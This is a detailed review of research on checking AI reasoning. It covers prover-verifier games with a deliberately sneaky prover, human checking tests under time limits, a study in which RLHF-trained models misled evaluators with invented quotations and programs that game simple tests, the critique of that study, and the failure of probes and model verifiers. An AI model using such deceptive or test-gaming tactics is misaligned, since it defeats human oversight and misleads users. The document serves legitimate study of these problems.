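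By the end of the first round the figure was close to 1, so even a tiny model could tell the provers apart by surface features. In the last round it stayed near 0.5. The easy differences in style had gone, so a verifier needed another way to tell good solutions from bad.

With the correctness-gated reward, which prioritises wrongness, the two provers remained easy to tell apart in every round. The number of steps needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently in those runs, and it fell between rounds 1 and 3. Kirchner and colleagues think the provers quickly settled into distinct styles, so the verifier had little need to learn any mathematics. The two results are consistent with each other, but the reward changed other things as well. Kirchner and colleagues also say better settings or more rounds might have helped.

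A score near 0.5 only rules out cues that a very small model can learn from a small set of examples. A verifier is larger and trains on more data, so it could still learn a subtler difference. Later verifiers also train on solutions from the early rounds, which still have obvious differences in style. The sneaky-only attacks test more directly whether a verifier relies on such cues, because the new provers can drop any habit of style that the verifier associates with wrong answers.

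## The 45-second human checking test

Kirchner and colleagues use small verifiers mainly as stand-ins for people, so they also tested whether solutions written to satisfy a small verifier are easier for people to check. They gave paid human checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution and counted how often the checkers were right. The main study used solutions from the helpful prover, the starting model and a prover trained only for correctness. The sneaky prover's solutions appeared only in an earlier, weaker pilot.

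### How the study worked

The correctness-only prover received a reward whenever its final answer was right, and no verifier scored its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues took its solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and the helpful prover's solutions from the end of each training round, using the runs in which the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute.

For each test problem, they kept at most one correct and one incorrect solution from each prover. They dropped problems that yielded only one kind. For about a third of the problems in each round, all 128 attempts were correct or all were incorrect.

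The researchers assigned the solutions at random to 75 checkers, and each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every training stage. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. The researchers paid checkers for completing the tasks and never told them whether a judgement was right. They collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

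They also excluded four people whose results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which slightly raises the absolute accuracy. For example, if those four scored 50% and the other 71 averaged 80%, including them would lower the average to 78.4%. But the exclusion shouldn't favour any one prover, because everyone judged solutions from every prover.

Checkers were instructed to judge the whole solution and forgive clumsy language. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or outside help, and anyone who ran out of time had to guess from what they had read. The solution in the sample task adds up the weights of several animals and their container. It includes the phrase "since the pink frog is a green toad", but its arithmetic is sound and its answer of 260 pounds is right. The labels depended only on the final answer, so a checker who rejected a right answer because of faulty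 reasoning was counted as wrong.

### What the checkers could and couldn't judge

Checkers reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate when judging solutions from the correctness-only prover. Its solutions had grown longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

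People became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they could judge its solutions as accurately as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

Kirchner and colleagues present these results as plots and describe them in words. The only figure OpenAI gives in prose is that people made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. It doesn't specify the training stages or the error rates. Guessing produces 50% errors on a balanced set, so unless people did worse than guessing on the highly optimised solutions, their error rate on the less optimised ones was at most a little over 25%. An increase from 10% to 19% would fit OpenAI's statement, as would one from 25% to 48%, which is barely better than guessing.

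Training the helpful prover improved problem-solving about half as much as correctness-only training did. This comparison may exaggerate how much legibility training limits that improvement. Kirchner and colleagues concede that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

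They also split the results for the starting model and the correctness-only prover by difficulty, dividing each set of solutions into quarters by how often the model solved the problem. Legibility fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which are the ones where a user most needs to check the solution.

The breakdown also matters because the test keeps one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which gives a rare slip the same weight as a typical answer. A problem that the model solves 127 times out of 128 contributes one solution of each kind, just like a problem that it solves only once. Overall accuracy in the test is therefore not an estimate of how well people would judge the same model's ordinary output.

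The main study also does not test soundness for people, because its incorrect solutions were models' failed attempts at correct ones, not attempts to mislead.

### The pilot with sneaky solutions

The claim that people get worse at judging sneaky solutions rests on the pilot, in which ten people had up to one minute to judge each solution. They correctly labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell from round to round. The abstract reports this finding alongside the main result without a caveat, while the appendix and the plot caption describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

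The problem is that checkers saw the solutions in order of round, starting with round 0, over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

Learning can't explain a fall in accuracy, because it would make people more accurate in later rounds. If people did learn, the true decline would be larger than the measured one. Fatigue could lower accuracy even if the solutions had not changed. The pilot can't separate fatigue from subtler errors because the later solutions always came later in the month. GPT-4's ratings of the same kind of solution suggest that the flaws became more localised, but they are not evidence about people.

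Another possible problem is that nearly all the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong by the end of a round. Unless the pilot balanced them with correct ones, a checker could have scored well by rejecting everything, and checkers who became more willing to accept solutions would have scored lower even if the solutions were no harder to check.

The human results for provers trained purely to raise the verifier's score also come from the pilot. People's accuracy on these provers' solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. With only ten checkers, that is weak evidence of no effect, and Kirchner and colleagues say only that they lack evidence of an improvement. The main study corrected the ordering problem but left out the sneaky solutions.

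### What a time limit measures

With unlimited time, most adults could judge almost any solution to a grade-school problem correctly, however badly written, by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. A time limit makes this harder, so it creates a gap between prover and checker that the problems alone would not.

Anyone who takes the 45-second test as a guide to how people will check superhuman systems is assuming that lack of time and lack of knowledge have similar effects. But a hurried reader has most trouble with long solutions, while a reader who doesn't know the subject can study a two-line argument for an hour and still miss that it misuses a theorem.

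The time limit is also tight for the amount of material. The sample task has roughly 240 words, followed by a long chain of additions. At 240 words a minute, a checker would read 180 words in 45 seconds. According to the instructions, checkers may not be able to read everything, and this is deliberate, so the test partly measures how well people judge a solution they have skimmed.

The time limit particularly disadvantages the correctness-only prover because its solutions were long, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from length alone. Repeating the test with limits of 45 seconds, two minutes and five minutes would help show how much. If the difference between provers disappeared with more time, the solutions optimised for correctness were only slow to check; otherwise, they were also confusing.

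*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) treated time very differently. Undergraduates checked solutions to grade-school problems from the same benchmark, some with errors that the researchers had inserted. They saw the solutions in one of four formats, either as ordinary step-by-step text or in an interactive display. The researchers kept 125 people and excluded four who averaged under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds a question, reasoning that they had probably guessed or become distracted. These limits allowed an average of six minutes a question but not 15 seconds, whereas in the 45-second test a quick, correct judgement is a sign that the solution was legible.

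Kirchner and colleagues average the checking time over correct judgements only, which can hide how hard the solutions are to check. Suppose people judge half the solutions correctly in 15 seconds. The other half would take them a minute each, so they guess at the 45-second limit and are right half the time. The average time is then 25 seconds for correct judgements and 30 seconds for all judgements. Without the limit, the average for all judgements would be 37.5 seconds. As solutions become harder to check, more of them are left out of the average for correct judgements.

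It is also hard to tell how much the checkers relied on the written solution. Zhu, Truong and colleagues tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) by showing 19 undergraduates an AI's answers to competition-style maths problems, with or without its reasoning. Half the answers were wrong. The students judged the answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning.

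Each student judged eight items of each kind, making 152 judgements per condition, so the difference is four judgements and isn't good evidence that the reasoning did harm. The scores do show that people can get over 80% on a balanced set without seeing any reasoning, because they can work on the problem themselves. A written solution helps most when the checker could not have judged the answer without it. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same items to language models that had to respond without working anything out, the models' accuracy rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the reasoning.

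The 45-second test has no condition in which people see only the problem and the final answer. A test score of 80% would be 30 points above that baseline if people scored 50% in such a condition, but only 10 points above it if they scored 70%.

### Two kinds of error in one figure

A fall in checking accuracy could mean that people accept more wrong solutions or that they reject more correct ones. Both are plausible with the correctness-only prover, because a checker who cannot follow a solution might trust the model and accept it, or might reject it as gibberish.

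Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, also separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers. The first quantity is *sensitivity*, written $d'$. The second is the *criterion*, written $c$, which measures response bias. If we treat a mistake in the solution as the signal, let $H$ be the share of incorrect solutions that a checker rejects and $F$ the share of correct solutions that they reject. Then

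$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. The formulas assume that the checker's impressions of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width. A positive $c$ means that the checker is reluctant to reject. Here are three invented checkers:

| Checker | Incorrect solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy, half wrong | Accuracy, 5% wrong |
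|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 56% | 6% | 1.68 | 0.70 | 75% | 92% |
| Cleo | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Ben can distinguish correct from incorrect solutions as well as Ana can, but he needs more evidence before he rejects one. On a balanced set, he is less accurate than she is and scores the same as Cleo, who is worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. So if checkers score 80% on one prover's solutions and 75% on another's, the second prover's solutions may be harder to judge, or they may only have made the checkers more trusting.

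A balanced set does not remove this ambiguity, since Ben and Cleo tie on such a set. Kirchner and colleagues know which solutions were correct, so they could resolve it by reporting, for each prover, the rejection rates for correct and incorrect solutions separately.

Zhu and colleagues partly achieve this with a score called *balanced verifiability*. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the reasoning. They then measure the rater's accuracy in each group when the reasoning is shown, and average the four figures. A rater who accepts every answer scores only 50%, as with balanced accuracy.

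Among several models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters were worse at spotting their wrong answers. This fits the results for the correctness-only prover, but the raters here were language models. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though many researchers would call it moderate.

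A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a checker misreads a sound step and rejects a solution that contains a mistake elsewhere, the 45-second test counts the judgement as correct. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter measure alongside judgement accuracy. Participants who think an answer is wrong give feedback on the step where they see the error, and the researchers count how often this feedback leads the model to a correct answer. People must therefore give useful feedback on the mistake, although the result also depends on how well the model uses it.

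### When errors are rare

Half the solutions in the 45-second test were wrong, whereas a user of a good model might see one wrong solution in twenty, or one in a hundred. A model verifier with a fixed threshold accepts wrong solutions and rejects correct ones at the same rates whatever the mix. People's error rates can change with the mix because they remember what they have just seen.

Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

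*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one. The criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations, while the 0.13 change in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The direction of the criterion shift was very consistent, but its size may be an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

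If checkers of AI solutions respond in the same way, they will check less like Ana and more like Ben. Among 1,000 solutions of which 50 are wrong, Ana accepts 10 wrong ones and Ben accepts 22. Ben is much more accurate overall because he wrongly rejects only 57 correct solutions, while Ana rejects 190. But Ana is the better checker if the aim is to catch the rare solution that would do harm.

They may not respond in this way. The comparisons covered medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and none involved reading an argument. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which the checkers in the 45-second test never did. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the shift reverses, and they begin to include borderline cases in the rare category. A checker who did this would start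 marking sound solutions as flawed. Either effect is possible, because checking a proof involves both searching for a flawed step and deciding whether a doubtful step counts as flawed.

Changes in attention may matter as much as changes in criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they blame most of the misses on wandering attention. Searchers also decide when to stop looking, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how some fall into a habit of quickly answering that nothing is there. Someone who has just read fifty correct solutions in a row may skim the next one. The 45-second test gives people little chance to become complacent because half the solutions are wrong.

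Giving checkers more time may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. The equivalent for AI solutions would be to mix in batches with many known errors and tell checkers how they did, but checkers would then also reject more correct solutions.

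One practical reason to use balanced sets is that measuring the effect directly would require many more judgements. If only 5% of the solutions had been wrong, about 800 of the 15,983 judgements would have been of incorrect solutions, or about 100 for each of the eight sets of solutions. A measured miss rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, too wide to detect most differences between training rounds.

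## False approvals by human evaluators after training on human feedback

The 45-second test combined two kinds of mistake in one accuracy figure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training a model to win approval. The models had only 7 billion parameters and were old by 2026, and other researchers have found serious faults in the training. The paper matters mainly for its method, which measures correctness, approval and false approval separately.

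In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

### The tasks and the evaluators

In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The right answer was the one that three to five people had settled on with no time limit. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

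For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. The researchers had removed ten applicants for each task after a trial round, including readers who always agreed with the model's arguments, so the remaining evaluators were probably less gullible than ordinary users.

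The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, though reading it all would take 15 minutes at 240 words a minute. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know which model had written an output, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

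Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task. One used a general reward model, trained on users' preferences between chatbot replies, and the other used a task-specific reward model, trained on earlier human judgements of arguments about these passages. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward matched human verdicts more closely than true correctness did.

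### What changed after training

Wen and colleagues found that true correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The other results were as follows.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Checking accuracy | 59.2% → 51.8% | 57.1% → 41.5% | 68.7% → 54.3% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
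| Rise in false positive rate | 23.5 points | 24.1 points | 18.3 points |
| The same rise in relative terms | 50% | 59% | 62% |

On the reading task, the false positive rate rose from 41% to 65%. The paper's abstract says that it "increases by 24.1%", meaning percentage points. Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows* reported that people were 24 percent more likely to approve a wrong answer, but a relative rise of 24% would have taken the rate only to 51%.

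Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so the comparison isn't affected if training changes which questions the model gets wrong. Each reading question had two options, so both models chose the same wrong answer, and the difference in the rate comes from their arguments.

Each setting had only about 100 such questions. If one person judged each output, the margin of error on the change is about 13 points either way, so the rises are clear but their size is uncertain. Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the rises, because readers used the full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

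### Why approval alone is not enough

A rise in approval without a rise in correctness does not prove that a model has become misleading. Its explanations may have helped people recognise right answers that they used to reject. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 50 of them right:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval | Checking accuracy | False positive rate |
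|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35 | 20 | 55% | 65% | 40% |
| After, with clearer explanations | 45 | 20 | 65% | 75% | 40% |
| After, with more persuasive errors | 35 | 30 | 65% | 55% | 60% |

Correctness is 50% in every row, and approval rises by ten points after either kind of training. Only the last row has a higher false positive rate.

The published changes are enough to work out which case applies to Wen and colleagues' models. Approvals consist of true and false approvals, errors consist of false approvals and false rejections, and correct outputs consist of true approvals and false rejections. Therefore, as shares of all outputs,

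$$\text{false approvals} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{approvals} + \text{errors} - \text{correct outputs}).$$

If correctness stayed exactly level, the added approvals break down like this:

| | Change in approval | Change in false approvals | Change in true approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

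A two-point change in correctness would shift the last two columns by only one point each. Almost all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs. If the evaluators had only become more trusting, they would also have approved more right outputs, so they had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

With the task-specific reward, checking accuracy fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. If about half the answers were right, people must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. This may be partly because "not sure" counted as a rejection, which penalised right answers with weak arguments.

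### Could the model have learned to be right?

The finding that correctness did not improve is the most doubtful part of the paper. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to settle the questions. A model trained on such passages can still learn to argue well without being able to learn to answer correctly. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

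They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, giving both it and the reward model the full passages and having Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but took the restored text out again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, though. The missing text explains most of the lost accuracy, but they go too far in attributing the reward hacking entirely to missing information, because the older model or one of the other changes must have played a part.

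They tested only the general reward, with a tight computing budget, and did not repeat the human study, so their result does not show whether people would still approve a larger share of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues expect a smaller effect on people too, because they regard fooling the reward model as an important precondition for fooling humans. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original study, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%, although each wrong answer would be harder to catch.

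### How wrong outputs won approval

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts alongside the outputs to see what had persuaded people. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. After training, they were more convincing. In an answer about open-access publishing, the trained model produced quotations full of figures on research spending, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

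The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the passage. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model defended one answer throughout and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator approved the trained model's program and recognized that the original model's was wrong. Training had rewarded something close to this, since the model earned reward for passing two simple tests of the kind that evaluators tend to write.

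The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Wen and colleagues measured the incorrect programs and found fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. They did not count the other tactics in the same way, so the examples show how people were misled but not how often each tactic misled them.

The unreadable code may have another cause. Chandna and colleagues found that training limited programs to 384 tokens, which could reward dense code. They also found that it cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. But in the forum version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming result. The rise in false approvals from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the more reliable of the original paper's findings, though it comes from a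 reward the experimenters wrote by hand.

### Misleading by accident and on instruction

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied *U-Sophistry*, short for "unintended sophistry". They contrast it with *I-Sophistry*, in which researchers deliberately induce a model to mislead, for example by instructing it to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover is an example of I-Sophistry.

A prover trained for approval is a weaker test of soundness than one instructed to deceive because, like the goodharting attack on small verifiers, it is not specifically rewarded for being wrong. The false positive rate it produces estimates how often people will accept the mistakes of a model trained that way. The instructed deceiver is a stronger test only if it is capable and has had enough training, and its tricks may not resemble the errors that ordinary training produces.

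Wen and colleagues trained their models on a substitute for the human evaluators' verdicts. The behavior the models learned still led the evaluators to approve wrong answers. Training directly on the evaluators' verdicts might have produced even higher false positive rates, so 70% may not be the upper limit.

Methods that detect deliberately planted deception may not work on RLHF-trained models either. Wen and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect wrong programs, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. Earlier researchers had reported near-perfect detection (99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance) with a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues' result covers only one family of probes on one small model.

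Chandna and colleagues dispute that the misleading behaviour was unintended in any useful sense. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues call this a major bug that the paper never mentions. An appendix table does show that the passage wasn't among the reward models' inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission or the shortened passages.

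In a reply published with the forum version, Wen's team say they withheld the passage on purpose because people with little time cannot check long documents. They also say that shortened inputs are common in training software. Chandna and colleagues answer the first point by noting that the judges in the earlier research cited as precedent had other aids for checking an argument. One forum commenter argues that the faults make the experiment a study of *model organisms*, which are models that researchers build to display a particular flaw. Wen's team use that term in their reply and say that intention is a matter of degree.

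The disagreement matters little for soundness, because the human evaluators had the passage and still approved most of the wrong answers, however the model came to write them. But it matters a great deal for predicting the effect of ordinary RLHF, which might be much smaller if the developer's reward model had access to the evidence.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained further models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post on related theoretical work, describes another way missing information can distort a reward. A model gives a desirable answer, then secretly alters a file to make the answer appear true, and an evaluator who can't see the change rewards the answer.

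### Later measurements

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report quantities related to the human false positive rate, and few compare that rate before and after training. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, people identified the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time with ordinary step-by-step text and 85.2% with an interactive graph. The difference suggests that false approvals depend partly on how a solution is displayed, though neither figure is a false positive rate.

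Zhu and colleagues compared versions of one model before and after *direct preference optimisation*, a simpler way to train on preferences between outputs. They looked at wrong answers to grade-school maths problems that language-model raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. When shown the reasoning, the raters still accepted 28.3% of these answers from the model before preference training and 39.8% from the model after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent reasoning hid the errors. But the two versions did not necessarily fail on the same problems, so the later mistakes may simply have been harder to spot. Wen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing shared failures.

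An answer may also seem plausible because of features unrelated to its argument. Human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and said their workload was overwhelming. Invented quotations would score well by those standards, as they did in the reading task.

*RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of a model's advice before collecting people's feedback on it. Models trained on immediate feedback received higher ratings at first, but those trained on hindsight feedback received higher ratings later and benefited users more. Hindsight feedback could reduce false approvals where mistakes have visible consequences, such as a program that fails in use. It would help less with the reading task, where someone who accepts a wrong answer may never find out.

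## Fifteen models checking one another's solutions

Wen and colleagues had one group of evaluators judge two versions of a model to measure how training changed the false positive rate. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the prover and the verifier to see how the rate depends on each. Fifteen models solved the same problems and then checked one another's solutions, which gives 225 pairings of prover and verifier. No model was trained against another or told to deceive, so the results describe how well verifiers catch ordinary mistakes.

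### How the study worked

Fourteen of the models were openly available and had 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The fifteenth was GPT-4o. All fifteen were old by 2026. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in three domains: 2,347 maths problems from grade-school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions on 14 subjects, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one.

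Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The share of correct ones is the model's *pass rate* on that problem, $p_G(x)$ for model $G$ and problem $x$. A model's *capability* is its average pass rate over a set of problems, and this applies to verifiers too, so a verifier's capability is how well it solves the problems itself. A problem's *difficulty* is the average pass rate across a set of models $\mathcal{G}$:

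$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} p_G(x).$$

Despite the name, a high value means an easy problem.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the capability gap in training compute, within one model family. Pass rates allow comparisons between families, where a larger model can be weaker than a smaller one. For example, Qwen2.5-72B is the weaker model when it checks Qwen3-32B's solutions, although it has more than twice as many parameters. Its pass rate on one group of hard maths problems is about 40%, against about 60% for the newer Qwen3-32B.

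For the checking stage, Zhou and colleagues took eight of each model's 64 solutions to each problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible. Each verifier checked more than half a million solutions across the full set of problems. For each solution, the verifier wrote an explanation and then a verdict. If it gave no usable verdict, they counted it as half an acceptance and half a rejection.

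### Why verifiers reject right answers to hard problems

In all three domains, verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions as problems got easier. Their true negative rate, the share of incorrect solutions they rejected, showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets the wrong answer will reject a correct solution. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

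To see how common this was, they had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. Such mistakes are therefore a major cause, but about six in ten wrongful rejections remain unexplained. Some of these may have been justified, because a weak model can reach the right option on a hard multiple-choice question by bad reasoning, and a verifier that rejects the reasoning is still counted as wrong.

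Solving and comparing also explains why verifiers had a balanced accuracy below 50% on hard questions in ordinary-language reasoning, which is worse than accepting everything. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, so its true positive rate is zero. If incorrect solutions are split randomly between the two wrong options, half of them match the verifier's answer and are accepted. The true negative rate is then 50% and balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, two wrong answers match only one time in nine, so balanced accuracy is 44%. In maths, where an answer can be any number or expression, chance matches are rare and balanced accuracy would approach 50%.

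A verifier of this kind catches a wrong answer only if its own answer differs. Its true negative rate therefore depends on how often the prover and verifier make the same mistakes, which matters a lot when the two models are related.

The result for wrong answers did not hold for every type of verifier. Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These got better at rejecting wrong answers as problems got easier, so the lack of a trend may be limited to models that check quickly.

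### Stronger provers make mistakes that are harder to catch

The prover has the largest effect in the study. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions from stronger provers in all three domains. True positive rates were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger provers.

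Zhou and colleagues compared all the provers on the same problems, keeping only those that every model had got wrong at least once. Otherwise, strong provers' mistakes would have come mainly from hard problems and weak provers' mistakes from problems of every kind. For each problem, they randomly chose one wrong solution per model, and they repeated the random choice eight times. The fall also appeared with three different checking instructions, with the two long-reasoning verifiers, and with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B.

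Weak provers' wrong solutions are easier to recognize. Asked for the chance that two numbers, each chosen from the first six primes, have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly says that the sum is odd if exactly one of the numbers is 2. It then adds that case to the even ones and concludes that the chance is 100%. When strong provers are wrong, they more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reason consistently from it. GPT-4.1-mini checked nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors in calculation or fact, and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in solutions from more capable models.

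Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar change in their sneaky prover, whose errors became less obvious as it trained against the verifier. Here, general improvement at solving problems produced the change, without anyone training the provers to hide anything.

The 17% figure may still be too low. If a benchmark's answer is wrong, a strong model that solves the problem correctly will usually be marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts its solution will be recorded as making a false positive. Such problems are more likely to be included because every model, even the strongest, must have failed at least once. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent mistakes with several tools, but these tools compare a solution with the benchmark's answer and would not reveal an error in that answer.

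### What an acceptance is worth

The fall in the true negative rate removes most of the information in a verifier's approval. Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions from either prover, which is an assumption but close to the measured pattern. For 1,000 solutions:

| Prover | Share correct | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
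| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 475 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 475 of 500 | 415 of 500 | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 855 of 900 | 83 of 100 | 91% |

When half the solutions are correct, acceptance by the verifier raises the chance that a solution is right from 50% to 75% for the weaker prover, but only to 53% for the stronger one. The last row is more realistic for a strong prover. The 91% precision in that row comes almost entirely from the prover, which was right 90% of the time before anyone checked. The verifier still passes 83% of the errors. Most of its rejections are also mistakes, since 45 of the 62 solutions it rejects are correct.

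*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as precision minus the prover's accuracy. It is 25 percentage points in the first row, 3 in the second and 1 in the third. Verifier gain is meant to predict how much a prover improves if it keeps trying until the verifier accepts. In tests with 144 pairs of small models, it predicted well which pairs would improve most.

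Precision calculated over a whole benchmark can be a poor guide to how much a verifier improves a prover's accuracy. Suppose a prover always solves one problem and solves another once in a hundred attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones. Overall precision is 91%, which is 41 points above the prover's accuracy of 50.5%. But if the prover retries until the verifier accepts, it will still be wrong on the second problem about 91% of the time, so its accuracy rises by only 4 points. Most of the 41-point difference arises because most accepted solutions are to the easy problem. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating the benefit separately for each problem.

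They found that checking helped fairly weak provers most, which can make a weaker prover nearly as accurate as a stronger one. On 181 moderately easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. The effect was usually smaller when they used all the problems in a domain, with filtering closing 30% to 50% of the difference between a weak and a strong prover.

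### Does a more capable verifier help?

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more also checked solutions better, in a nearly linear relationship. This relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues divided the problems by difficulty.

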